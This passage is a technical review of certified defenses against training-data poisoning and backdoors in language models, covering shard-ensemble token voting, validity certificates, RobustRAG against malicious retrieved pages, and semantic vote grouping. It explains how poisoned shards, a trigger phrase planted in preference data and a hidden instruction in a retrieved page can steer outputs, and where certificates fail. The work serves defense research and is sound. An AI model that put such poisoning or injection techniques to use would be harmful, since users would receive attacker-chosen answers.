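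In a run-time vote, every shard model receives the whole prompt, but it is still hard to count votes for answers that are worded differently. If the models vote repeatedly while generating an answer, a trigger that flips one close vote can change all the text after it, so every vote needs a sufficient margin.

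## Can the ensemble vote one token at a time?

Ghitu and Wicker recover the vote margin by having the shard models vote on one token at a time instead of a whole answer. All S models receive the prompt and the text written so far, called the prefix, and each votes for a next token. The system adds the winning token to the prefix, and every model continues from the same text, even if it voted for a different token. This repeats until the end marker wins. Each step is a classification with one label per token in the vocabulary, so Levine and Feizi's margin rule applies to it.

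Suppose the eleven models that gave eleven different answers about bleach and ammonia vote one token at a time. Of the eight that advise against the mixture, four begin with "No", two with "Never" and two with "Mixing". The other three begin with "Yes", so "No" wins by 4 votes to 3. After that the models agree much more, because few sentences that start with "No" go on to recommend the mixture. All eleven may now vote for the same second token, including the three that voted for "Yes".

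### From one token to a whole text

A text is stable up to the smallest certified radius among its tokens, including the end marker. The proof is by induction and holds for any budget k up to that radius.

- **First token:** The models see only the prompt, which poisoning does not change. At most k models change their votes, and the first token's radius is at least k, so the same token wins.
- **Every later token:** Suppose all earlier tokens are the same as before. Then the models see the same prefix as in the clean system, and the vote is the one the developer counted. Again at most k votes change, so the same token wins.

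The same k poisoned shards can vote maliciously at every step, but each token's radius already allows for k bad votes. The radius for the whole text is therefore the smallest radius of any of its tokens, however long the text is.

The second part of the proof fails if an earlier token can change. In the bleach example, the first vote has a margin of 1 and a radius of 0. The second has a margin of 11 and a radius of 5, but that radius holds only after "No". One poisoned example can turn a "No" vote into a "Yes" vote, making "Yes" win 4 to 3. The models then vote on what follows "Yes", so the 11–0 vote no longer applies.

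This also makes small details hard to protect. Ghitu and Wicker note that a quantity such as "2.3g" is probably four tokens. To guarantee the quantity, the developer needs a large enough margin on all four and on every token before them, including harmless choices such as "Add" over "Pipette".

### Adding up probabilities

A vote doesn't account for how confident each model is. The system can instead average the models' probabilities for each token and pick the token with the highest average. Poisoning a shard can change its model's probability for a token by at most 1, so k poisoned shards can change any average by at most k/S. The worst attack lowers the leading token's average by k/S and raises its closest rival's by the same amount, so a gap above 2k/S between the two averages is enough to certify the leading token.

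Neither rule is always better. The table shows two cases with 20 shard models that are choosing between "Never" and "You".

| Probabilities | Vote | Certified radius by voting | Gap between averages | Certified radius by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 models give "Never" 0.55 and "You" 0.45 | 20–0 | 9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 11 models give "Never" 0.95 and "You" 0.05; 9 give "Never" 0.45 and "You" 0.55 | 11–9 | 0 | 0.45 | 4 |

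Averaging helps when the majority is confident and the minority is unsure, but hurts when every model leans slightly the same way. A more careful calculation slightly improves the guarantee in the first row, because poisoning a model that gave "Never" a probability of 0.55 can lower that probability by at most 0.55. One poisoned shard then narrows the gap by 0.055 instead of 0.1, and the radius rises from 0 to 1.

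These radii hold only if the system picks the token with the highest average probability. If it samples from the average distribution instead, an attacker can change the output without closing the gap. If one poisoned model out of 20 gives a harmful token a probability of 1, that token appears 5% of the time, even if the other 19 models give it a probability of 0. Over 20 tokens, the chance that one poisoned shard changes the text somewhere can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

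Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, also object that averaging dilutes one model's unwanted behavior but does not block it. They train one model on each of several datasets from different suppliers and combine the models token by token. Under their quorum rule, a token's score is the q-th highest of the probabilities the models give it, so a token needs support from at least q models to score well. The system rescales the scores to add up to 1 and samples from them.

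In one test, four models were trained on separate datasets. Three learned to end each reply with a joke, and each of the four learned a different odd opening word. With a quorum of three, 104 of 128 replies ended with a joke and none began with any of the odd words. When all four models had to agree, no replies ended with a joke.

But the quorum is not a certificate. Narang and colleagues trained one, two or three of four models on bad medical advice and again used a quorum of three. Of the ensemble's 80 replies, 1 was bad with one bad model, 13 with two and 36 with three. Two bad models had a clear effect even though they fall short of the quorum. One reason may be that rescaling can enlarge a low score when all the other scores are low too.

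They also train a single new model on the combined text. It takes less compute to run than the ensemble and closely matched the ensemble's behavior in their tests. But a single model produces no votes to count, so a developer could not compute a certificate when a triggered prompt arrives.

### Following every branch

A certificate can still hold after a close vote if the developer can list everything that might follow the vote. Xiang and colleagues do this for answers based on retrieved web pages. Their system gives the language model one page at a time, adds up the next-token probabilities and compares the two leading tokens. If the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, the system chooses the leading token. Otherwise it uses a fallback token, which the model picks without seeing any pages.

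Suppose the threshold is 4 and the attacker can insert one page, which can change the gap by at most 1. There are three cases, based on the gap among the honest pages:

- Above 5, the leading token always wins.
- Above 3 and up to 5, the attacker can decide between the leading token and the fallback token, but cannot force any other.
- From 3 down, the system always uses the fallback token.

In the middle case, the developer follows both continuations, which produces a tree of possible texts. The guaranteed quality is the score of the worst text in the tree.

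Xiang and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with ten retrieved pages of which one could be malicious. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100. With the model Mistral-7B and a threshold of 4, the average score was 63.4 without an attack and at least 51.2 under any attack. The undefended system scored 78.4 without an attack. A threshold of 1 raised the score without an attack to 71.2, but more steps then fell into the middle case. Some trees grew to more than a thousand texts, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 from each of those. The resulting lowest average, 45.6, is an estimate because the texts they did not score could include worse ones.

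The same method would work with shard models if the fallback token came from a model that the attacker could not poison. Each case would cover a wider range of gaps, because each poisoned example can change the gap by 2. An inserted page only adds probability to a rival token, while a poisoned shard model also takes its probability away from the leader.

Without such branching, averaging requires the shared prefix, just as voting does. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for small changes to the prompt. Its bound on how far a mixture of models can drift holds if all the models are measured along the same reference text.

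### How many changes does a harmful token need?

The certificates so far guarantee stability, which fails when any other token wins. Ghitu and Wicker's main contribution, Targeted Partition Aggregation, certifies validity by counting how many votes an attacker must change to make a particular harmful token win.

Suppose 20 shard models split their votes 9, 6, 4 and 1, with the single vote going to the harmful token. Changing two votes can alter the output, because moving them from the leader to the runner-up makes the count 7 to 8. The certified radius for stability is therefore 1. The harmful token needs considerably more changed votes to win, because it has to beat all three rivals. The attacker does best by moving votes to it from whichever rival is ahead.

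After m changes, a harmful token that started with v votes has v + m. To win outright, it must leave every rival with at most v + m − 1 votes. The attacker therefore has to remove every rival vote above that limit, using no more than m changes. The number of changes needed is the smallest m for which

Σ max(0, V − (v + m − 1)) ≤ m,

where V is a rival's number of votes and the sum runs over all rivals. In the example:

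| Changed votes (m) | Votes for the harmful token | Most votes a rival may keep | Votes the attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |

Five changes are enough and four are not, so the certified radius for validity is 4.

Ghitu and Wicker print a formula for the same quantity, but with their definition of the vote counts it gives 6 for this example, which would certify a budget of five although five changes succeed. The formula includes the votes the harmful token already has, so it returns the token's final number of votes instead of the number of changes. The error can be large. If 500 models split 300 to 200 against the harmful token, the formula gives 250, but 51 changes are enough. Subtracting the token's starting votes gives 5 and 50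 for the two examples, which are both right if ties go to the harmful token. When the harmful token starts with no votes, the printed formula is safe, though sometimes slightly too cautious.

To certify against a harmful phrase, the developer gives the shard models the beginning of the phrase, counts their votes for the next token, and repeats this for each later token. Ghitu and Wicker then take the smallest radius among the tokens, as they do for stability. This is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to prevent the complete phrase. The attacker has to win every vote, so the phrase requires at least as many changed votes as its hardest token. For example, if one changed vote can make the models write "mix bleach with" but "ammonia" then needs five, the phrase needs at least five.

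All of these counts assume that one poisoned example controls a shard's vote. For classifiers, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many changed labels each shard model can withstand, so it certifies larger budgets. A vote on a token could use these numbers too, but the method relies on a mathematical shortcut for very wide networks and covers only changed labels.

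### Certificates for preference training

Ghitu and Wicker tested both kinds of certificate on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference dataset. They divided it into 20 shards and trained a copy of a small language model on each.

To measure validity, they used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers as the harmful texts. They gave the shard models the first part of each answer and checked whether the attacker could force the answer's next token. The validity horizon is the average number of tokens before the attacker can do this. The table shows their results for OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

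| Poisoning budget (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a certified first token | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Average stable prefix, plain vote (tokens) | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Average stable prefix, run-off (tokens) | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Average validity horizon (tokens) | 20.78 | 19.67 | 19.34 | 14.69 | 9.21 |

With 20 shards, certifying a token at a budget of nine requires at least 19 models to agree. That many agreed on the first token for 45.5% of prompts, but on the second for at most about 5%, since the average was 0.50 certified tokens per prompt. At the same budget, Gemma2-2B had a certified first token on just 9.6% of prompts. Rezaei and colleagues' run-off helps most at intermediate budgets, but even against a single poisoned example it certifies only about eight tokens, roughly the first half of a sentence.

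The validity horizons are longer because a harmful token usually starts with few votes. They may also be too long if the code used the printed formula and some harmful tokens already had votes.

It is also unclear how the models voted on stability. The main text describes models that vote on each token in turn, but according to the appendix, each shard model wrote its answer to a prompt only once, whatever the voting rule, and the program stored the answers. If so, the program compared, for example, the third token of one finished answer with the third token of another, and the models were not continuing a shared prefix.

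Voting on stored answers one token position at a time still gives a valid certificate, since each answer depends on only one shard. But the winning tokens may not form a sentence. If two models write "Never do that" and others write "It is dangerous" or "Please do not", the most common token in each position can come from a different answer. If the models instead continued from a shared prefix, the stable texts might also be longer, because the prefix would keep bringing the models back to the same sentence.

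### Voting on several tokens at once

Token-by-token voting is slow because every model has to wait for the others after each token. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model write a short phrase on its own and then vote on the whole phrase. The certificate works as before, with phrases in place of tokens. Longer phrases need fewer rounds of voting, but they split the votes among more wordings. If a phrase is as long as the answer, the models are voting on whole answers again, and the votes are split as they were originally.

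In tests with OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, the first two five-token phrases had about the same certified stability as the first ten tokens did under token voting. The next phrases were much more stable, but only because the models were giving stock refusals. Small shards made this problem worse because each model had learned less from its own data.

The validity certificates showed the same pattern, with a collapse into harmless text. They did need less computation, by a factor of five for five-token phrases.

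### One budget for many prompts

An attacker who wants to affect many prompts has to poison the same k shards for all of them. Poisoning a shard may help the attacker on one prompt but not on another, for instance because the shard's model already votes for the harmful token on the second prompt.

Ghitu and Wicker's collective certificate takes this into account. An optimization program searches for the choice of shards that changes the most answers in a batch of 100 prompts. The number of answers left unchanged is a guaranteed minimum, but the certificate does not identify which answers they are. If it guarantees 90 out of 100, the question about bleach may still be among the other ten.

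For OLMo-1B, the collective certificate lengthened the stable prefix from 6.14 to 7.28 tokens at a budget of one. At a budget of nine, it barely improved stability, raising the share of certified first tokens from 45.5% to 46.3%. But for validity, it raised the share of prompts with a certified first token from 54.8% to 99.0%.

That jump is hard to explain. An attacker who poisons any nine of the 20 shards can give a harmful token nine votes on every prompt at once, leaving at most eleven for all its rivals combined. Many of the prompts that nine poisoned shards can flip one at a time should therefore also flip together. The cause may be a condition in the printed program that lets the attacker use only the shards that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof requires the opposite. If the experiment used the condition as printed, its validity figures are far too high.

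Ghitu and Wicker present the certificate as a guarantee for conversations. If a poisoned system recommends a dangerous mixture and the user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker has to control the second answer too. But the program works with a fixed list of prompts, and the second prompt in a conversation includes the first answer. Once poisoning changes that answer, the votes the developer counted for the second turn no longer apply, just as a token's certificate no longer applies when its prefix changes. The user may also act on the first answer without asking again.

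### A test with a real backdoor

Ghitu and Wicker also ran an existing backdoor attack against the ensemble. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, would appear in replies to prompts ending with the trigger "What do you think?" They measured success by how much more often the subject appeared in replies to triggered prompts than it did with a model trained on clean data.

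The attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two temperatures. In the most striking case, OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject and a temperature of 0.8, its success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.73%.

The certificate cannot explain this drop, because with 20 shards it covers at most nine or ten poisoned examples. If a tenth of the data is poisoned and a hash function assigns examples to shards, every shard almost certainly contains poison. All 20 models may then have learned the backdoor, but the proof holds only when no more than half of them have.

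Shorter training may account for part of the result. To keep total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250. The share of poisoned data was about the same for both, but each shard model had a twentieth as many steps to learn the trigger. Testing a single model after 250 steps would show how much the shorter training matters.

Voting also suppresses anything that the models do at different points in a reply. Suppose each of the 20 models has a backdoor that makes it mention Tesla in half of its replies, but the mentions come at different points. Only a few models vote for "Tesla" at any one step, so the word rarely wins. An attacker who knew about the vote could train the models to start their replies with "Tesla", so that their votes would coincide.

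### Tool calls and prose

The paper's most impressive validity certificates are for AI agents that choose among external tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples covering 150 common tools into 500 shards of 100, then fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each shard.

The median radius was 249, close to the maximum of about 250. By their definition, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the call on a typical prompt. If the code counted votes correctly, at least 496 of the 500 models agreed on that prompt. If it used the printed formula and checked only the runner-up, a 300–200 split would have given almost the same radius, so the votes need to be recounted.

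Near-unanimity would be surprising among models that were each fine-tuned on only 100 examples, although it may come partly from the pretrained model they share. The ensemble was 67% accurate, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, the ensemble ran about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median radius to 163.

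Tool calls suit a validity certificate because the developer can list the whole harmful set. With 150 tools, each prompt has 149 wrong choices, and the developer can count the changes needed to cause each one. An attacker who makes fewer changes than the smallest of these counts cannot cause any wrong choice. The arguments of a call are harder to certify. A certificate for the choice of tool does not prevent an agent from choosing the right email tool but sending the message to the wrong address.

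The same difficulty arises throughout prose, because Ghitu and Wicker's certificate rules out only a particular string of tokens at a particular place in the reply. A developer who has ruled out "mix bleach with ammonia" at the start of an answer still has to consider "combine the ammonia with the bleach", the same advice in French, and the original phrase after the word "Sure". Each of these has its own prefixes and votes, so an attacker may need fewer poisoned examples to produce one of them than to produce the string that was ruled out.

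The first token shows the problem on a small scale. Ghitu and Wicker measure the first token separately because many attacks on safety training change the opening of a refusal, such as from "Sorry" to "Sure". The developer can list "Sure", "Certainly" and "Of course" as harmful openings and certify against each one. But an answer that begins with "To", like their example of harmful cleaning advice, may be safe or dangerous, so no list of first tokens can separate the two.

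## Can the ensemble vote on meaning instead of wording?

When the eleven shard models answered in their own words whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia, eight advised against it and three approved. A system that counted meanings would recover the 8–3 vote and apparently its certified radius of 2. It would also treat "mix bleach with ammonia" and "combine the ammonia with the bleach" as the same answer, which token voting cannot do. Whether the radius is valid depends on how the system sorts the answers into semantic classes.

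### Grouping answers by entailment

The usual method comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a paper on measuring how sure a language model is of an answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, though it looks unsure if they are counted separately.

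Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must also accept the other. They test this with an entailment model, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".

1. Put the question in front of every answer, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim.
2. Let the first answer start a class.
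3. Compare each later answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing class. If both directions come out as "entailment", the answer joins that class. If it matches no class, it starts a new one.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use GPT-3.5 as the entailment model to compare each new answer with the first member of a class. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also compares each answer with a single representative.

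One comparison per class is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A trained model's verdicts are not guaranteed to be transitive, even if sameness of meaning is. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the model's verdicts were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

### One poisoned shard may change only its own vote

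The proof behind every voting certificate is valid only if a poisoned shard can change no vote but its own. This condition holds when the vote is the answer's exact text. It can fail when the system groups answers by comparing them with each other, because a poisoned answer can then change how the other answers are grouped.

Suppose fifteen shard models say how much bleach to add to a bucket of water. Seven say a quarter of a cup, four say one cup and four say two cups. The margin is 7 − 4 = 3, which appears to certify the result against one poisoned example. An attacker poisons one of the seven quarter-cup shards so that its model answers "one or two cups". This answer entails neither amount, but suppose the entailment model mistakenly treats it as equivalent to both. The poisoned answer then joins the one-cup and two-cup answers into a single class, which wins 9 to 6. One poisoned example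 has changed the result, even though the other fourteen models gave the same answers as before.

With the three-step procedure, the attack works only if the poisoned answer comes before all the "one cup" and "two cups" answers, so that those answers are compared with it. If a "one cup" answer comes first, the poisoned answer joins that class, the "two cups" answers do not match its first member, and a quarter of a cup still wins by 6 votes to 5 and 4. But the attacker can choose to poison the first shard. Sorting the answers alphabetically would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could pick a wording that sorts early. If the system merges classes whenever an answer matches a member of each, the order does not matter and the attack always works.

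A poisoned first answer can also split the winning class. Suppose nine models give differently worded versions of the right answer and six give a wrong one. The attacker poisons the first of the nine so that its answer matches only four of the other eight. The right answers now form classes of five and four, and the wrong answer wins with six.

Neither attack would be possible if the pairwise test were a true equivalence relation. Each possible answer would then belong to exactly one class, whatever the other models wrote, and a poisoned answer could add a vote only to its own class. Kuhn and colleagues assume the test is transitive to reduce the number of comparisons, but a certificate would need a proof that it is.

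### How often do the comparisons fail?

An entailment model that is 95% accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers an attacker chooses. The certificate has to hold whatever text a poisoned shard model outputs, including a rare wording that the entailment model misjudges.

Misjudgments are common even when nobody is trying to cause them. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested several comparison methods on sets of 1,000 answer pairs in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Some of the methods embed whole texts and measure cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

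| Pair of answers | Method | Average similarity | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | General-purpose sentence embeddings | 0.91 | Low |
| Contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" | A language model's internal representations | 0.87 | Low |
| Two correct answers of very different lengths | Entailment model | 0.29 | High |
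| A correct sentence and the bare fact, such as "Paris" | Entailment model | 0.27 | High |

Embeddings group contradictory answers together, which could give a false answer the votes of true ones. Entailment models have the opposite problem. They separate answers that agree, which splits their votes and reduces the margin. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different classes, although the question only asked when a television service was launched.

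Negation is especially hard for embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, but negating one raises the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that in most of the embeddings it tested, a headline about polar bears and obesity was closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negation of a reference answer was among the texts most similar to it.

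On less contrived answers, the two approaches perform about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both with classes assigned by a person. On measures where 1 is a perfect match, entailment judged by a language model scored 0.71 to 0.86, and grouping by embeddings scored 0.60 to 0.88.

Better training reduces these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on examples of negation and hedging. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question along with the answer, and it improved existing measures of uncertainty in 120 of 126 tests. But for a certificate, the encoder would have to be right about every answer an attacker might write. An attacker could also poison the encoder's own training data. Hoche and colleagues trained theirs on one language model's answers, which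 a second language model had labeled correct or incorrect, and a budget that covers only the shards does not count poison in that data.

Long answers cause a further problem because they can partly agree. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into factual claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and group new answers to those questions. An ensemble could vote on each claim in the same way, but it would need a starting text. If that text came from a model trained on a poisoned shard, the attacker would decide which claims the other models vote on.

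### Asking a model to find the consensus

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the answers into one prompt and ask a language model to select the most consistent one, without sorting them into classes. This can work even when no two answers match. In their example, the question asks for a list of names, and the model selected the list whose names appeared most often in the other lists.

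With eight answers from Google's PaLM 2-L, the method reached 90.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote on the final number. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of answers rated truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%. Shuffling the answers made little difference. But with sixteen answers, the model's choice matched the ordinary vote less often, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and with counting.

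The larger problem for a certificate is that the method produces no vote count. The selecting model reads the poisoned answer together with the honest ones, so nothing limits the poisoned answer's influence to one vote. The poisoned answer could even contain an instruction to select it. Tests by Xiang and colleagues on question answering with retrieved web pages suggest how serious this could be. When they put ten pages into one prompt and hid an instruction in one of them, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's chosen answer to 66% of RealtimeQA questions and 85% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

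### Labels that depend on one answer

The simplest repair is to turn each answer into a label by a fixed rule that looks at nothing else. A poisoned shard can then change only its own label, and the usual margin of 2k + 1 certifies the winning label. A yes-or-no test of the response is the smallest such label, but many others are possible:

- **Numbers:** A program extracts the quantity and converts the unit, so "2.3 g" and "2,300 mg" get the same label.
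- **Chemical formulas:** A lookup table gives "copper(II) sulfate" and "CuSO₄" the same label, and "CuSO₃" a different one.
- **Tool calls:** A parser reads the tool's name and arguments and puts the arguments in a standard order.
- **Code:** The system runs every program on the same test inputs and uses the outputs as the label. Chen and colleagues describe votes of this kind. Two programs with the same label may still differ on other inputs, so the vote would miss a backdoor that the tests do not trigger.

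The rule has to label each answer without comparing it to the others. Suppose the system instead groups quantities that lie within 0.1 g of each other. Then 2.2 g and 2.4 g are separate until a poisoned answer of 2.3 g links them. Rounding to the nearest half gram avoids this, because 2.2 g always becomes 2.0 g, and both 2.3 g and 2.4 g become 2.5 g. But rounding separates 2.2 g from 2.3 g, so the winning group may lose some votes, and the certificate no longer protects the difference between 2.3 g and 2.4 g. A developer who cares about that difference needs finer labels, which reduce the margin.

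A language model can assign the labels if it runs deterministically, reads one answer at a time and picks from a list written in advance. In the example with fifteen shards, the list might contain a quarter of a cup, one cup, two cups and "other". The answer "one or two cups" then gets one of these labels, and a quarter of a cup still has 6 votes against at most 5 for any other amount. The model can still mislabel an honest answer, which may reduce the margin, but an attacker cannot cause that mistake by poisoning another shard.

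An attacker can also exploit how the system chooses which text to show the user. Suppose the label "no" wins the vote on mixing bleach with ammonia, and one poisoned model has answered "No, mix it with vinegar instead", which also produces toxic gas. That answer has the winning label, so the system could select it as the response. The certificate for "no" would still hold, but the user would read the attacker's advice. A safe system would release only the label, perhaps in a fixed sentence such as "No, do not mix them". This works for numbers and tool calls, but it loses most of what makes an open-ended answer useful.

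### A center in embedding space

Embeddings allow a different kind of vote, where the system picks an answer near the middle of the group. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed the idea in *Center Smoothing* for models whose outputs are images or other complex objects. To protect against small changes to the input, they ran the model on many noisy copies of it and returned the center of the smallest ball that held at least half of the outputs.

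The same argument works with shard models in place of noisy copies. Let z be the center the system returns, and let R be large enough that the ball of radius R around z holds more than S/2 + k of the S answers. With fifteen shards and a budget of k = 1, the ball must hold at least nine answers.

1. Changing k shards removes at most k answers from the ball, so it still holds more than half.
2. The changed ensemble has its own smallest ball with at least half of the answers. Its radius is at most R, because the original ball would also qualify.
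3. One ball holds more than half of the answers and the other at least half, so they share at least one.
4. That shared answer is within R of both centers, so the two centers are at most 2R apart.

Finding the smallest ball can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein return the output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R. Their certificates hold with 99% probability because Kumar and Goldstein sample the noise, but with a fixed set of shards the count is exact. Each answer's embedding depends only on that answer, so the method satisfies the one-shard-one-vote condition.

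The difficulty is that the ball can contain a sentence with the opposite meaning. The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The angle between two embeddings is such a distance. The two grant sentences have a similarity of 0.96, which is an angle of about 16°. If nine of fifteen answers lie that close to the center, one poisoned example is guaranteed not to move the output by more than 49°, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.66. The negated grant sentence had a similarity of 0.98, well inside that limit. To exclude a negation at that distance, the nine answers would need similarities of about 0.998 to the center, which differently worded answers will rarely have.

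The attacker might not have to move the center far, because the ensemble returns one of the shard models' own texts. If a poisoned model negates the typical answer, its text could still be close enough to the center to be returned. The certificate may rule out an answer on an unrelated subject, if the encoder places such texts far away, but it gives little protection against "never mix" becoming "mix".

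### Counting keywords

RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' defense against malicious web pages, comes closest to a working vote on meaning. The basic version has five steps.

1. Give the language model each page separately, along with the question. The model answers from that page or says "I don't know".
2. Extract the keywords from every answer, using a fixed list of uninformative words such as "but" and "then" to mark where one keyword or phrase ends and the next begins.
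3. Count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer does not raise its count.
4. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the number of answers or three, whichever is smaller, so ten answers give a threshold of two.
5. Sort the remaining keywords alphabetically and ask the model to answer the question from them, without showing it any pages.

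"Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Mount Everest" now count toward the same keyword, so there is no need to compare whole answers. One malicious page can add many keywords, but it raises each keyword's count by at most one. In the last step the model writes a new answer, so there is no need to choose which existing text to release, and the attacker's own wording never reaches the user.

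To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords the attacker could produce. Suppose the system retrieves ten pages and one may be malicious. The malicious page pushes out the lowest-ranked page, which leaves nine honest ones. "Everest" appears in seven of their answers, and "Sagarmatha" and "Nepal" appear in one each. If a keyword needs to appear in at least two answers to stay, "Everest" always stays. "Fuji" appears in no honest answer, so one malicious page cannot get it in. The attacker can decide only whether "Sagarmatha" and "Nepal" stay, which gives four possible sets. The developer runs the last step on all four and scores the results against a reference answer, and the lowest score is the guarantee.

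Each keyword of this middle kind doubles the number of sets, so fifteen keywords give 32,768 sets. Xiang and colleagues count the certification as failed if there are more than fifteen such keywords.

The printed procedure can miss an attack when few pages produce an answer. If only four honest pages produce one and the malicious page adds a fifth, the threshold falls to one, so the malicious page can introduce "Fuji" by itself. The procedure misses this because it lists only keywords from honest answers. Unless the code treats such cases as failures, some of the certified short answers may not be safe.

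RobustRAG's decoding version is the token-by-token method with a fallback token described earlier. It first drops pages for which the model is almost certain to output "I don't know". For short answers it uses no fallback, so certification requires a large enough gap at every token. This version needs access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword version works with any model that returns text.

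Xiang and colleagues tested both versions with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on 100 questions per dataset, with one malicious page among ten.

| Task | Certified share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, ordinary vote | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short free answers | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short free answers | 26–36% |

The certified share roughly halves when the system writes its own answer instead of choosing an option. Some of the drop comes from the task, since multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options.

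The defense loses little accuracy on short answers. With Mistral-7B and no attack, the keyword version scored 71% on RealtimeQA, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Real attacks did much less damage than the certified worst case. The hidden instruction that had succeeded on 66% of RealtimeQA questions succeeded on 15% against the keyword version and 5% against the decoding version. Both versions took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the undefended system.

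Keywords work less well for long answers, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. For biographies, the keyword version guaranteed an average score of 46.6 out of 100 with Mistral-7B, compared with 51.2 for the more cautious setting of the decoding version. Keywords also lose the relations between words. If the extraction rule discarded "never", then "never mix bleach with ammonia" and "mix bleach with ammonia" would leave the same keywords, and the model would have to infer which was meant.

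### From web pages to shards

The counting argument still works if shards replace pages and the shard models' answers replace the pages' answers. But poisoning a shard does more than inserting a page, because it also removes an honest answer, as in token voting. Xiang and colleagues cover a similar attack that rewrites existing pages. They go through every choice of pages to remove and certify what is left. With 20 shards and a budget of nine, as in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, there would be 167,960 choices of shards to remove.

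A cruder calculation avoids this. If k shards change, each keyword's count can rise or fall by at most k. With a fixed threshold t, a keyword with a count of at least t + k is always included, and one with a count below t − k never is. The attacker may control whether the keywords in between are included. This range is twice as wide as for inserted pages, so more keywords fall into it and the number of possible keyword sets grows quickly.

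The rewriting version has the advantage that a developer can start from a possibly poisoned ensemble, as with an ordinary vote, because replacing k shards is reversible. Xiang and colleagues instead certify against pages they know to be honest. If the list of texts that k changed shards could produce contains only one text, the output is stable.

Agreement may be harder to get from shards than from pages. A search engine retrieves pages that answer the question, so several often state the same fact. A shard holds an arbitrary part of the training data and may not contain the fact at all. The model trained on that shard might then guess, or answer "I don't know" and contribute no vote.

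The final step is the hardest to transfer. In RobustRAG, one language model turns the keywords into an answer, and the attacker cannot tamper with its training. If an attacker had planted the James Bond trigger in that model, a question that mentioned James Bond would activate it even if the shard models had voted correctly. The developer would have to train the writing model on data the attacker cannot alter, or have the shard models write the answer from the keywords by voting on each token. The second option gives the attacker no additional model to poison, since the same k shards are the only poisoned ones in both votes. The keywords might also help the shard models agree on the wording.

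## Can one certify a single behavior, such as refusal or toxicity?

The ensemble's simplest vote is on a behavior predicate, a fixed test that labels an answer yes or no. Each shard model answers the prompt, and the test converts its answer into a vote. Because there are only two labels, the votes cannot be split among many different outputs, and an odd number of shards prevents ties.

Suppose 25 shard models receive a request for instructions on making toxic gas from household cleaners. Twenty refuse and five comply, so the margin is 15, which equals 2k + 1 for k = 7. If an attacker flips seven refusals, the ensemble still refuses by 13 votes to 12, but an eighth flip changes the decision. As with any label, the test that classifies answers as refusals must be deterministic and read one answer at a time, but the proof holds even if the test misclassifies some answers.

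### When the answers are sampled

With fixed random seeds, the count is exact. With fresh randomness, each model has some probability of refusing, which the developer can estimate by drawing many answers. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If a model refuses in m of n answers, the lower limit on its refusal probability is the value of p at which m or more refusals would occur with a probability of only α:

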